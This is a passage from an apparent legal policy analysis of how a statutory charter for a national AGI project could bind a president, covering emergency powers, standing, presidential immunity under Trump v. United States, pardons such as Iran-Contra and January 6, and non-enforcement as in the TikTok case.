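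IEEPA would be less useful for building a project, because it does not provide for running a laboratory or taking over a purely American one. A president could declare an emergency over a rival's AI program and block transactions that involve foreign property. Such an emergency could last a long time, since Congress can end it only by passing a law, which the president may veto. Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

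Existing law also gives the government little power over private developers. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies would need new legislation to require approval for AI models, though emergency powers might allow restrictions in a true emergency.

### The commander-in-chief objection

Suppose the project is building a system for the armed forces, and the president orders a training run above the charter's limit because a rival is about to pull ahead. The president's lawyers would argue that Congress cannot stop a commander in chief from preparing the country's defenses. They would also have a practical point, because Congress sets limits in advance and may take months to change one that proves dangerous.

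Jackson's concurrence gives them some support. He would have allowed presidents the "widest latitude" in commanding forces against the outside world. But he stressed that only Congress can provide an army or navy to command, and he thought nobody would doubt that Congress could take over military supply as a government enterprise. A national AGI project would be close to that description.

Later cases mostly point the same way. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court struck down President George W. Bush's military commissions for detainees at Guantánamo Bay because they violated statutes on military justice, even though the country was at war. A president won against a statute in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Congress had ordered the State Department to list Israel as the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem if they asked, and the Court held that only the president may decide which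 governments the United States recognizes and what territory it treats as theirs. The recognition power is narrow, however, and the Constitution gives Congress several express powers over the armed forces.

The strength of the objection would depend on which part of clause 1 the president wanted to ignore. A limit on what the government builds rests on Congress's power to supply the military, and Congress has even made it a crime to develop biological weapons. A ban on domestic political uses is also fairly secure, since Jackson would not have given presidents wide latitude to turn military power inward against a lawful dispute. Congress's authority would be weakest if it barred commanders from using a finished system against an enemy during a war, and no court has decided a case like that.

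Congress could reduce the conflict by writing an emergency procedure into the charter, such as a waiver that lasts 30 days unless Congress extends it. Jackson preferred this method because it lets a government act quickly on terms set by law. A president who ignored a workable waiver would also find it harder to argue that breaking the law was necessary.

### Who could sue

The plaintiffs in all three cases had a clear injury. The steel companies had lost control of their mills. Five small businesses and twelve states brought the successful tariff suit, and Illinois objected to troops in its largest city. A chip maker or cloud company that the government forced to serve an AGI project would have a similarly clear injury.

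There might be nobody with standing to challenge an oversized training run in a government laboratory. Congress cannot solve the problem just by giving everyone a right to sue, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that people who sue under a statute still need a concrete injury.

Secrecy makes it harder to challenge a president in court for violating a statute. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized surveillance without the court orders that a 1978 statute required, citing in part his authority as commander in chief. The press revealed the program in 2005. In 2007 a federal appeals court threw out a challenge because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their own communications. The Supreme Court never decided whether the program was lawful.

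Individual members of Congress may lack standing to sue a president who ignores the charter. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Court dismissed a suit by six members against a law that let presidents cancel individual spending items. The members said the law diluted their votes, but the Court held that this was a loss of political power shared by all members and too abstract to count as a personal injury. It also noted that neither house had authorized the suit. A year later, New York City and others who stood to lose money under the same law challenged it and won. A full chamber would have a better claim to standing than individual members, but the law on such suits is unsettled, and a president's allies might control the chamber.

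Congress could give some people a more concrete stake by making compliance with the charter a term of the contracts with companies that supply the project, or by protecting the pay and jobs of engineers who refuse to exceed the charter's limits. An engineer who lost a job for refusing could sue over the dismissal, and the court might then have to decide whether the order broke the charter. The charter should also name the court that hears such cases. Two small businesses won an early ruling against the tariffs in a federal district court, but the Supreme Court ordered their suit dismissed because it belonged in the trade court.

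### Losing slowly and switching laws

The tariff ruling supports two different views of what a statute can do. The optimistic view is that presidents still obey when they lose. Trump's administration stopped collecting the emergency tariffs and had to refund importers. Monthly revenue from import taxes fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026 (Wiseman, 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*). The laws the administration used as replacements had time limits or required investigations, which gave opponents new grounds to sue.

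Zachary Price, a law professor, is less hopeful in Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Decision Does Little to Check Trump's Unilateral Actions* (2026). He welcomes the ruling because it holds Republican presidents to the same standard as Democratic ones, but he expects presidents to keep looking for ways to make policy alone. He considers Congress's control of spending a more important check, though lawsuits over withheld money also face difficulties.

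Delay is another reason for pessimism. The government kept collecting the emergency tariffs while it appealed, so the first of them had been in force for about a year when the Supreme Court ruled. During a year of appeals, the government could finish an unlawful training run, and the president could then look for another law that would permit using the model.

A president starting a national AGI project would have fewer laws to rely on than Trump had for tariffs. Kavanaugh listed several statutes that expressly allow tariffs, but no statute expressly authorizes a national AGI project. Congress could narrow the choice further by applying clause 1 to every federal training run above the limit, whichever law the president cites.

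## Trump v. United States: criminal immunity and exclusive presidential powers

Clause 2 of the example charter makes misuse of the project's systems a federal crime, whoever commits it. Whether prosecutors could use it against a former president depends on the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. United States* (2024). The case arose from the first criminal prosecution of a former president for conduct in office. In August 2023, a federal grand jury indicted Donald Trump on four counts over his efforts to overturn the 2020 election. Prosecutors alleged, among other things, that he had pressed state officials to change the results, organized false slates of electors, and tried to get the Justice Department to open sham investigations of election fraud.

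Two lower courts held that a former president has no immunity from prosecution. The Supreme Court disagreed on July 1, 2024, by six votes to three, and sent the case back for a trial judge to decide which of the alleged acts were official. The judge never decided, because Trump won the November election and the special counsel, Jack Smith, dropped the case under the Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting sitting presidents. Predictions about how the ruling would apply to an AGI project are therefore mostly inferred from Chief Justice Roberts's opinion.

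### Exclusive powers, other official acts and unofficial acts

A president has absolute immunity when using an exclusive power, one that Congress may not regulate and courts may not review. The Supreme Court reasoned that if Congress cannot act on a subject, it cannot criminalize the president's conduct on that subject, even through a law that applies to everybody. Chief Justice Roberts took three examples from earlier cases: pardons, the dismissal of executive officials whom the president appointed, and the recognition of foreign governments. He then added the much broader power to decide which crimes to investigate and prosecute. Trump was therefore absolutely immune from prosecution for his discussions with Justice Department officials, including his threat to replace the acting attorney general, even if the investigations he wanted were shams.

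For all other official acts, a former president has at least presumptive immunity. These acts include anything "not manifestly or palpably beyond" the president's authority. To overcome the presumption, prosecutors must show that applying the criminal law to the act would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch's powers and work. The Court left open whether immunity for these acts should be absolute too.

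Roberts considered Trump's attempts to persuade Vice President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes while presiding over the count in Congress. Their conversations about Pence's duties were official, so Trump was presumptively immune. Prosecutors could respond that the president has no role in the count, and that Pence was presiding as president of the Senate, which is not an executive job. But Roberts noted that presidents rely on the vice president's tiebreaking vote in the Senate, and that the threat of prosecution might inhibit their discussions. He left the trial judge to weigh these arguments.

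Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that prosecutors could hardly ever prove there was no danger of intrusion, so presumptive immunity would work like absolute immunity. The law professor Shalev Roisman is less sure. He argues that courts need not apply the test literally and have found ways around similarly strict standards before (cited in Morrison, 2025, *All the President's Men*).

A president has no immunity for unofficial acts. The Supreme Court relied on *Clinton v. Jones* (1997), which let a private lawsuit go ahead against President Bill Clinton over alleged conduct before he took office. The majority did not classify any act in Trump's indictment as unofficial, although his own lawyer had conceded that some of them sounded private. Justice Barrett, who joined most of the opinion, would have classified the effort to organize false electors as private, because the Constitution gives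 states the power to appoint electors and gives the president no role in appointing them.

### Motive, evidence and timing

Judges may not consider a president's motives when they decide whether an act was official. They also may not treat an act as unofficial merely because it allegedly broke a generally applicable law. The Supreme Court took both rules from *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), a suit by an Air Force employee who said he had lost his job in retaliation. In that case, the Court refused to examine President Richard Nixon's reasons and held that former presidents are absolutely immune from damages for official acts.

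The rule on motive creates a problem for clause 2, because "misuse" often depends on purpose. A president might use an AI system to search a senator's messages for evidence of a foreign spy or for blackmail material. Congress could partly avoid the problem by defining the crime by observable facts, such as running the system on the communications of a candidate or member of Congress without a court order. Prosecutors would then not have to prove a bad motive, but the president could still claim immunity.

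Prosecutors also may not use immune official acts as evidence for a charge about unofficial ones. Barrett refused to join this part of the opinion, arguing that jurors in a bribery trial need to hear about both the payment and the favor it bought. Roberts replied that prosecutors could still cite the public record to show that the president performed the official act, and could introduce evidence of what the president had demanded or received in return. But they could not introduce testimony or private records from the president or advisers that probe the act itself.

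A secret AGI project might leave no public record. Suppose a president takes money from a foreign company and gives the company access to a classified model. Prosecutors might be able to prove the payment but have no admissible evidence of what the company got for it. The charter could require a signed order for every grant of access and set a date for publishing it, though no court has decided whether such an order would count as public record.

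Timing could also defeat a prosecution. A former president can appeal the denial of immunity before trial, which adds months or years. Most federal crimes have a five-year limitation period, so the period for an offense committed early in a two-term presidency could expire before the president left office. Congress could prevent this by pausing the limitation period for clause 2 offenses while a president is in office.

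### The dissenters' examples

Sotomayor listed three acts that she thought the ruling would protect: ordering the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to assassinate a political rival, organizing a military coup to stay in power, and taking a bribe in exchange for a pardon. To illustrate the Supreme Court majority's evidence rule, she described a president who says in an official speech that he will stop a rival at any cost, then privately hires a hitman. She argued that the murder indictment could not mention the speech. In a separate dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that a president may remove an attorney general, but asked whether he may do so by poisoning him.

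Roberts accused the dissenters of "fear mongering on the basis of extreme hypotheticals." He said the Court had decided only that immunity covers a president's official discussions with the attorney general, and had left the other allegations to the lower courts. He thought it more likely that each new president would prosecute the last one than that the dissenters' hypotheticals would happen. One of the laws in Trump's indictment broadly bans conspiracies to defraud the United States, and Roberts thought prosecutors could use it against almost any president accused by critics of neglecting drug, gun, immigration or environmental laws.

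Roberts did not say that prosecutors could charge a president for the assassination or the coup. The bribery example is weaker, because his discussion of evidence assumes that bribery trials remain possible. The assassination example is harder to dismiss, because commanding troops is an official function and a court could not consider why the president gave the order.

### Three orders to an AGI project

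Suppose a president orders the project's AI to disable a rival country's data centers, although the charter forbids that use. The order is clearly official, since the Supreme Court listed command of the armed forces first among the president's duties. Military command is less clearly an exclusive power. Delahunty and Yoo, in *The Presidential Immunity Decision*, treat it as one, but Roberts did not include it among his examples of exclusive powers, and the Constitution also gives Congress war powers. Vladeck, in *91. The Broader Article II Implications of the Trump Immunity Ruling*, begins a discussion of exclusive power by recalling the Bush administration's claims to nearly limitless wartime authority. A president's lawyers would probably revive those claims.

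If command is not an exclusive power, the president would still be presumptively immune, and prosecutors would struggle to show that a trial over a military order posed no danger of intruding on executive power. Their best argument would rest on a charter statute that expressly denied the president this use of AI. Courts decide whether an act is official by first asking whether the president had authority to take it, and Roberts cited the steel seizure as a case where the president had none. An express statutory ban might therefore put the order "manifestly" beyond presidential authority. But the employee in *Fitzgerald* also argued that his dismissal violated statutes, and he lost. Roisman (2025), in *Trump v. United States and the Separation of Powers*, argues that the Court's approach offers no method for telling exclusive powers from shared ones or for settling disputes over shared powers.

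In a second case, the president orders the system to read the messages of domestic opponents and compile files on them. The level of immunity could depend on who receives the order. If the president tells the attorney general to do it as part of a criminal investigation, he or she can claim absolute immunity for the order, even if the investigation is a sham. If the president tells the project's director to do it, the order would probably be covered by presumptive immunity, because Roberts listed overseeing intelligence gathering among the president's duties. Prosecutors could try to rebut that presumption by arguing that Congress has regulated domestic surveillance for decades without preventing presidents from doing their job. The president could reply that the targets had foreign connections, and the court could not ask whether that was the real reason.

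An order to help the president's re-election campaign is the most likely of the three to be unofficial. Roberts accepted that a president sometimes speaks as a candidate or party leader, and he told courts to consider the content, form and context of the speech. If campaign staff used the project's system to write personal messages to millions of voters, prosecutors would have a fairly good case.

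The case would be harder if the president told the project's director to have the system inform the public about the administration's achievements. Roberts thought most of a president's public communications were probably official, and the Justice Department has read a criminal ban on grassroots lobbying narrowly so that presidents can promote their programs. If the messages went out in October to undecided voters in swing states, a judge could consider that, but not whether the president wanted to win votes. Clause 2 would be easier to enforce if it banned giving any campaign or party access to the system, whatever the reason.

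### Goldsmith on powers Congress cannot regulate

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President George W. Bush, thinks the immunity itself will change little. In *The Relative Insignificance of the Immunity Holding in Trump v. United States* (2024), he argues that presidents depend on subordinates who can still face charges, and that a lawless president already had ways around the criminal law. He also says Sotomayor's SEAL Team 6 example does not follow from the Court's opinion.

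One way around the law is to get a favorable legal opinion. Prosecuting someone who relied on the government's assurance that an act was lawful can violate due process. At oral argument, Smith's own lawyer said this principle would generally protect a president who had followed the attorney general's advice, unless the two had conspired.

Justice Department lawyers also apply a rule that general criminal statutes do not cover a president if they might conflict with the president's constitutional role, unless Congress has plainly said they do. William Barr used this rule in a 2018 memo, shortly before he became attorney general, to argue that the main obstruction law did not reach Trump's alleged acts in the Russia investigation. Barrett rejected the rule for cases like Trump's, but executive branch lawyers could still apply it to clause 2, and they might not consider the words "whoever commits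 it" plain enough. Congress should therefore name the president in the clause, which would remove the argument about wording but not the immunity.

Goldsmith expects the ruling's account of exclusive powers to have more effect. Executive branch lawyers often work on questions that no court has decided, and they rely heavily on general statements favoring the president in Supreme Court opinions. Roberts gave them many such statements, and his description of the power to investigate and prosecute was especially broad. Goldsmith finds it hard to see how *Morrison v. Olson*, the 1988 decision that upheld an independent prosecutor, can survive it. If he is right, Congress probably could not create a prosecutor for clause 2 whom the president had no power to direct. A president could then tell the Justice Department not to bring such charges against anyone.

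Trump has already done something similar with the law banning TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The Supreme Court had upheld the ban, but on his first day back in office Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days and to tell companies that they had not violated the law. This is the main example in Goldsmith's *The President's Favorite Decision*, written early in Trump's second term. The Court had said in *Kendall v. United States* (1838) that a president has no power to forbid the execution of a statute. Goldsmith thinks the immunity ruling gives Trump's order some support, but doubts that the Court would extend the ruling that far.

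The ruling on investigations concerned the Justice Department, and training an AI model is not law enforcement, so most of the charter's limits on a laboratory should be outside this exclusive power. But Goldsmith sees no obvious reason why the power would stop at the Justice Department. If officials used the project's AI to choose suspects or look for tax fraud, a president could argue that the charter's limits on those uses were unconstitutional. Morrison argues that this part of the ruling makes the president's conduct lawful, instead of merely protecting the president from punishment, and that its logic could therefore cover subordinates too. He wants courts to limit the ruling. If they accepted his reading of it, they might be unable even to block an abusive investigation.

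### How the administration has used the ruling

The administration has relied on the ruling in disputes unrelated to prosecuting a president. An ABC News review of the 29 emergency applications it had filed at the Supreme Court in Trump's second term found that nearly a third directly cited Roberts's opinion, and that together they referred to it at least 21 times (Dwyer, 2026, *After sweeping SCOTUS presidential immunity ruling, Trump wields it broadly in push for power*). Government lawyers used the ruling to argue for an unrestricted power to dismiss officials, for unreviewable control over terrorism, trade and immigration, and for the president's authority to send troops to help with law enforcement. The White House budget office's general counsel had also argued, before taking the job, that the ruling supported a power to withhold money Congress had appropriated.

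The argument has failed at least twice. In April 2025 the Court did not accept that the wrongful deportation of Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador was a foreign relations matter beyond judicial review, and it left in place an order to facilitate his release. In the Chicago National Guard case, the government said a lower court had intruded on the president's core powers as commander in chief, but a majority denied its request. That decision rested on the wording of a statute, so it does not settle whether military command is an exclusive power.

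By April 2026 the Court had often ruled for the administration, especially on dismissals, but had not cited the immunity ruling as a reason. Dwyer quoted Sarah Isgur, editor of SCOTUSblog, as saying that nobody yet knows what the case means and that a future Court will have to define it. A cautious drafter would therefore not assume that the justices have adopted the administration's reading.

The ruling may also affect what a president feels free to do. Some scholars told Dwyer that it had at least a psychological effect on Trump and his team. Trump has pushed for the indictment of perceived opponents, including former FBI director James Comey, New York attorney general Letitia James, and Smith. He also called for the arrest of six Democratic members of Congress who had told service members in a video that they could refuse unlawful orders, but prosecutors failed to secure an indictment.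 Grand juries and judges can still stop a case, but an investigation can harm its target even if no trial follows. AI would let a government investigate many more people at once.

### The case for immunity

Delahunty and Yoo defend the ruling as a logical extension of *Fitzgerald*. They argue that if the fear of paying damages can make a president too cautious, the fear of prison would do so even more. They give the example of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda supporter killed by a CIA drone in Yemen in 2011. President Barack Obama had to weigh the duty to protect the country against a citizen's right to due process, and in their view he should have been able to decide without worrying that a hostile successor might prosecute him.

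A similar worry could affect decisions about AGI. A president who learned that a rival's system was attacking the power grid might have an hour to decide whether to respond with the project's own AI. The president might hesitate for fear of violating a criminal statute written by legislators who never imagined the situation, and people could die because of the delay.

Sotomayor argued that ordinary legal defenses already deal with cases like al-Awlaki's. Criminal law often excuses officials who act with public authority, and in 2010 the Justice Department concluded that this principle could make a lethal operation against al-Awlaki lawful. A charter could include a comparable defense for emergencies. But a defendant must usually wait until trial to use such a defense, and the majority thought even the prospect of a trial could make a president too cautious.

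Delahunty and Yoo also share Roberts's fear that each party will use prosecution to take revenge on the other. Sotomayor replied that the country had gone more than two centuries before it first prosecuted a former president, and only over very serious allegations. Whittington (2024), in *Presidential Immunity*, is more cautious because experience with independent counsels suggests that investigations of high officials may be fairly common and controversial. Trump's pursuit of his opponents since 2025 makes the fear of revenge more credible. It also shows the ruling's drawback, since a president who directs an improper prosecution is absolutely immune for doing so.

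Even these defenders do not claim that the ruling follows from the Constitution's original meaning. They call the evidence against immunity strong and concede that the Court relied instead on precedent and the nature of the modern presidency. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* sets out much of that evidence. The Constitution expressly protects members of Congress for what they say in debate but gives presidents no similar protection, and Alexander Hamilton wrote that former presidents would be liable to prosecution "in the ordinary course of law." Later presidents seem to have agreed. Gerald Ford's 1974 pardon proclamation said that Nixon had become liable to possible indictment for offenses against the United States.

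In *Immunity After Trump*, Schmidt (2024) focuses more on remedies and argues that courts now offer none against a president for completed official wrongdoing. *Fitzgerald* had already ruled out damages, but before *Trump* nearly everyone assumed that prosecutors could charge a former president.

Congress may have little power to lift this criminal immunity. *Fitzgerald* left open whether Congress could expressly allow damages suits against former presidents, but Schmidt notes that Roberts gave no sign that Congress could lift criminal immunity in the same way. *Disqualification, Immunity, and the Presidency*, a response essay in the Harvard Law Review Forum, similarly objects that the ruling largely removes Congress from the question. Barrett's opinion, which no other justice joined, would leave Congress a larger role, because she thinks it may sometimes use criminal law to regulate a president's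 official conduct where the two share authority.

### What can still reach a president

These limits do not apply to impeachment. The House and Senate can consider official acts, exclusive powers and motives, and they do not have to prove an ordinary crime. A breach of clause 2 could therefore help justify removing a president even if no prosecutor could bring the charge in court. But the Senate has never convicted a president, which requires a two-thirds vote. In February 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Trump over the attack on the Capitol, ten fewer than necessary. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* recalls that Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, voted to acquit and said that former presidents were still answerable in the courts.

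The Supreme Court rejected Trump's claim that the Senate must convict a president before prosecutors can bring charges. But Sotomayor pointed out that even a president convicted by the Senate would keep immunity for official acts. A president's opponents can impeach if they control the House, but they usually need many votes from the president's own party to convict. Congress would also need to learn about any abuse, which would be difficult if the project's records were classified.

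Elections check presidents more in their first term than in their second, because the Constitution bars them from being elected a third time. Delahunty and Yoo think presidents who cannot run again will show restraint out of concern for their legacy. Voters can still punish the president's party, but not for a deployment they don't know about.

Courts can issue injunctions without punishing the president. The steel companies sued the secretary of commerce, and an AGI supplier or an injured company could likewise sue the project's director. Schmidt calls such suits the backbone of American public law, but worries that Roberts's reasoning could weaken them. In *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), the Court said it had no power to bar a president from carrying out official duties, and the Justice Department still cites the case. Schmidt wants the Court to state clearly that presidents have no immunity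 from injunctions. Until it does, a charter should assign each important duty to a named official, so that a court can order that official to obey the law without ordering the president to do so.

Prosecutors can also still charge a former president for unofficial acts, unless a pardon prevents it. Clause 2 would be most useful against private gain, for example if a president copied the project's model for a family business. It would also apply to a president who kept the model's weights after leaving office, because a former president cannot perform official acts.

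## The Iran-Contra and January 6 pardons: whether subordinates would face prosecution

Goldsmith argued that presidential immunity is less worrying because presidents depend on subordinates who can still face charges. Clause 2 of the example charter covers those people too, from the project's director to the engineers, military officers and company staff who would carry out an order. But a president can pardon them or tell the Justice Department not to charge them.

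### What a pardon covers

The Constitution lets a president pardon "Offences against the United States, except in Cases of Impeachment." The power covers every federal crime, including military ones, but not state crimes.

The Supreme Court set out the scope of the pardon power in *Ex parte Garland* (1867). Augustus Garland, an Arkansas lawyer who had sat in the Confederate Congress, held a pardon from President Andrew Johnson. An 1865 statute still barred him from practicing in federal courts because it required lawyers to swear they had never supported the rebellion. The Court held 5–4 that Congress could not continue punishing an offense the president had pardoned. It added that a president may pardon an offense at any time after it is committed, including before charges, during a case or after conviction.

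President Dwight Eisenhower reduced a soldier's death sentence to life in prison on the condition that he never receive parole. The soldier objected that no statute provided for such a sentence. In *Schick v. Reed* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the condition, reasoning that the pardon power comes from the Constitution alone and that Congress cannot reduce it.

A line in the charter forbidding pardons for clause 2 offenses would therefore almost certainly be void. Such a ban would require a constitutional amendment, and a political scientist quoted in *Trump Renews Talks of Pardoning White House Staff* (Radcliffe, 2026) gave a pending proposal to limit pardons "virtually no chance" of passing.

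*Garland* does limit pardons to offenses already committed, which helps the charter because a president can't pardon anyone in advance for breaking clause 2. If engineers kept an illegal system running after a pardon, each further day of use could be a new offense.

### The Iran-Contra pardons of 1992

In the mid-1980s, officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had barred the government from aiding. A panel of judges appointed Lawrence Walsh as independent counsel in December 1986, and he charged 14 people and won 11 convictions. An appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North and John Poindexter because testimony they had given under immunity might have influenced witnesses.

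On December 24, 1992, four weeks before he left office, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Summary of Prosecutions*, drawn from Walsh's final report, records how far each case had gone.

| Official | Post during the affair | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Caspar Weinberger | Secretary of defense | Trial on four felony counts due January 5, 1993 |
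| Duane Clarridge | Senior CIA officer | Trial on seven felony counts due in March 1993 |
| Clair George | CIA head of covert operations | Guilty of two felonies, awaiting sentence |
| Elliott Abrams | Assistant secretary of state | Guilty plea to two misdemeanors, two years' probation |
| Alan Fiers | CIA Central America chief | Guilty plea to two misdemeanors, one year's probation |
| Robert McFarlane | National security adviser | Guilty plea to four misdemeanors, two years' probation and a fine |

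The pardons also covered any offense within Walsh's jurisdiction that he had not yet charged. Of the 14 people he had charged, only Thomas Clines, a former CIA officer, went to prison, for tax crimes.

Bush explained the pardons in a White House proclamation, *Grant of Executive Clemency* (1992). He said that the men had acted from patriotism, had not sought to profit and had already suffered heavy losses to their savings and careers. He also objected to what he called the criminalization of policy differences, writing that "the proper target is the President, not his subordinates." His argument had some force in 1992, but if a president pardoned subordinates on this ground now, after the immunity ruling, prosecutors could seldom charge the president instead.

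Walsh (1992), in *Text of Walsh Response to Bush Pardon*, replied that the pardons completed a cover-up that had lasted more than six years. He objected mainly that Weinberger had withheld his extensive notes from investigators for years. By the time the notes surfaced, the time limits for some charges had passed and witnesses said they had forgotten events. Walsh believed that the notes showed a conspiracy among senior officials to lie to Congress, and that earlier disclosure might have led to impeachment proceedings against President Ronald Reagan.

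The pardon also spared Bush a possible appearance in court. He had been vice president during the affair, and Walsh had learned only on December 11 that Bush had failed to hand over his own notes. Walsh told The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour (1992) that these notes could have led to Bush being called as a witness at Weinberger's trial. Bush answered that nothing was left to reveal, since a congressional committee alone had interviewed more than 500 people and reviewed 300,000 pages. Walsh's final report found no proof that Bush had committed a crime. Weinberger himself had opposed pardons for earlier defendants. In an August 1987 note reported by the Roanoke Times, he called pardons by Reagan "a terrible idea" that would confirm suspicions about what Reagan had known.

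Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief, faced four Iran-Contra counts in Virginia but avoided trial without a pardon. The judge ruled that certain classified information was relevant to his defense, then dismissed the case after Attorney General Richard Thornburgh refused to release it. The same thing could easily happen in a clause 2 trial, where the evidence would include what a secret model can do and how officials used it. A president who wanted to protect an engineer might only have to keep that evidence from being released.

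### The January 6 clemency and later pardons

On January 20, 2025, President Trump granted clemency on a much larger scale, to supporters who had joined the attack on the Capitol in 2021 while Congress was counting the electoral votes that confirmed his defeat. The Justice Department's *Status of Prosecutions Related to the Siege of the Capitol* reported that about 1,583 people had been charged, some 608 of them with assaulting, resisting or obstructing police. Lawfare counted 1,270 convictions, including 1,009 guilty pleas.

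On his first day back in office, Trump cut the sentences of 14 people to time served and pardoned everyone else convicted of offenses related to the January 6 attack. His proclamation, *Granting Pardons and Commutation of Sentences for Certain Offenses* (Federal Register, 2025), also directed the attorney general to seek the permanent dismissal of all pending indictments. ABC News (2025) had counted roughly 300 unresolved cases two weeks earlier. Just Security's *What Just Happened* (2025) puts the number of people pardoned at about 1,600, but that figure includes the unresolved cases, which were dismissed rather than pardoned.

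The January 6 defendants were not officials following orders, so the episode is an imperfect guide to an AGI project. But it does show that a mass pardon need not name its recipients. Trump named only the 14 people whose sentences he commuted and identified those he pardoned by the event they had taken part in. A president could pardon "all persons who worked on" a project in the same way, without disclosing who they were.

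Recent presidents have also pardoned officials and others who faced no federal charges at the time. In his last hours in office, President Joe Biden pardoned General Mark Milley, the public health official Anthony Fauci and the members of the House committee that had investigated the Capitol attack, because he feared that Trump would prosecute them. In November 2025 Trump pardoned dozens of people involved in the effort to overturn the 2020 election, including his former chief of staff, Mark Meadows, and Jeffrey Clark, a former Justice Department official.

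Trump has since talked about pardoning his current staff. When Time asked whether he would pardon officials if Democrats regained power and investigated them, he said, "Yeah, sure I'd do that," according to The News International's *Trump open to preemptive pardons for administration officials* (2026). Later in October, Radcliffe cited a report that White House lawyers were considering pardons for lower-level officials in areas such as immigration, trade and the military. Trump said that day that he had not thought about it but would be allowed to. By early November he was willing to pardon everyone who had worked in his administration if necessary, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says He'll Use Preemptive Pardons* (2026).

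He had not announced such a pardon by December 4. The day before, he signed 63 pardons and commutations, some for drug and Clean Air Act offenses, but the White House had not released the full list by the next morning, according to the Associated Press' *President Trump signs more pardons and commutations* (2026). Even without a pardon, talk of this kind can weaken clause 2, because staff who expect a pardon have less reason to refuse an illegal order.

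### TikTok and the choice not to enforce a law

Subordinates hardly need pardons while a friendly president is in office, because the Justice Department will probably not charge them. Walsh could pursue Reagan's officials because a statute gave him independence from the attorney general, but Congress let that statute lapse in 1999. In its immunity ruling, the Supreme Court later described investigation and prosecution as an exclusive presidential power.

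The TikTok law shows how far a president can take this control. In April 2024, Congress voted by large majorities to bar app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok starting January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. A company that broke the ban could owe $5,000 for every American user, but only the attorney general could sue to collect. The law let a president extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* two days before the deadline.

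TikTok went offline in the United States on the night of January 18. Trump, who would take office on the 20th, promised online that companies would face no liability for keeping it running, and its hosting companies restored service within hours. His order suspending enforcement for 75 days did not invoke the statute's extension, and he had not made the required certification. He signed further suspensions in April, June and September.

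Apple and Google waited longer than the hosting companies. They kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February, when the Justice Department assured them in writing that they would not be penalized. In letters that became public in July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told the companies that they had broken no law and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period the letters covered.

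The matter ended in January 2026 with the sale of TikTok's US business to a new American company, with Oracle and two investment firms as its leading shareholders. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the statute treats an app as foreign-controlled. Congress got roughly the change of ownership it wanted, a year late and on terms the president negotiated. No court ruled on whether the suspensions were lawful, and Goldsmith had doubted from the start that anyone would challenge them in court.

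### What this means for companies supplying an AGI project

Suppose a cloud company hosts the project's training runs, the charter fines suppliers who take part in a run above the legal limit, and the president orders such a run. Like Apple's and Google's lawyers, the company's lawyers would see a clear ban, a potentially ruinous fine and an administration asking them to go ahead. The company might refuse at first, but after a letter like Bondi's it would probably cooperate, especially if it held other government contracts.

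The company would still be taking a risk. The federal government usually has five years to sue for civil penalties, long enough for another administration to take office and bring a case. The company could argue that it had relied on the attorney general's assurance, but no court has decided whether an attorney general can permanently give up the government's claims under a law the president simply declines to enforce. If the penalties were criminal, a pardon would remove the risk. Trump pardoned the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX in March 2025, apparently the first presidential pardon of a corporation.

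Congress could reduce a supplier's confidence in such letters by letting someone other than the attorney general enforce the penalties. The False Claims Act lets private people sue contractors who cheat the government and keep part of the money recovered. If the charter made compliance a condition of payment, an employee could sue over a false certificate of compliance. But judges nearly always dismiss these suits when the Justice Department asks them to. A federal judge in Florida also ruled in 2024 that the suits violate Article II, although several appeals courts have upheld them. If Congress gave a right to sue to people with injuries of their own, such as those whose messages the system had read, a president would find it harder to block their suits.

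### Whether subordinates share the president's immunity

The Court in *Trump v. United States* did not mention immunity for subordinates, and most commentators concluded that subordinates have none. Morrison thinks they are wrong about one important group of orders.

Morrison distinguishes two kinds of immunity. The first only blocks a remedy. A president cannot owe damages for official acts, for example, but the acts may still be illegal, and the official who carried them out may be liable. The second applies when Congress had no power to make the rule at all, so nobody can break it. Morrison places immunity for the president's exclusive powers in this second group. He relies on the Jerusalem passport case, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, in which the statute directed the secretary of state to act. The Supreme Court treated it as a command to the president and refused to enforce it against either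 of them.

By Morrison's reasoning, Justice Department officials who opened a sham investigation on the president's orders would share the president's absolute immunity. He suspects the protection may extend beyond the department. Federal law makes it a crime for White House staff to ask the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular taxpayer, and an aide who did so at the president's direction might now have a defense.

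Morrison does not welcome this result, and he identifies several limits. The official must have acted on the president's instructions, which could be hard to prove if a former president declined to confirm giving them. The president's control of investigations also should not include a power to violate constitutional rights, for example by prosecuting people for their political views. Subordinates can still be prosecuted when the president's power is not exclusive. Morrison agrees with Goldsmith that an order to assassinate a rival would not be an exercise of exclusive power, so the soldiers who obeyed it could probably face trial.

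Squires (2025), in *Writing a Rule for the Aegis*, sees the danger elsewhere, in the possibility that judges might extend presidential immunity to thousands of officials for all kinds of official acts. The Supreme Court worried that the threat of prosecution would make presidents overcautious, and the same reasoning could apply to their staff. Squires argues that judges should refuse to extend it, because a government that nobody can prosecute destroys the rule of law that a strong executive is supposed to serve.

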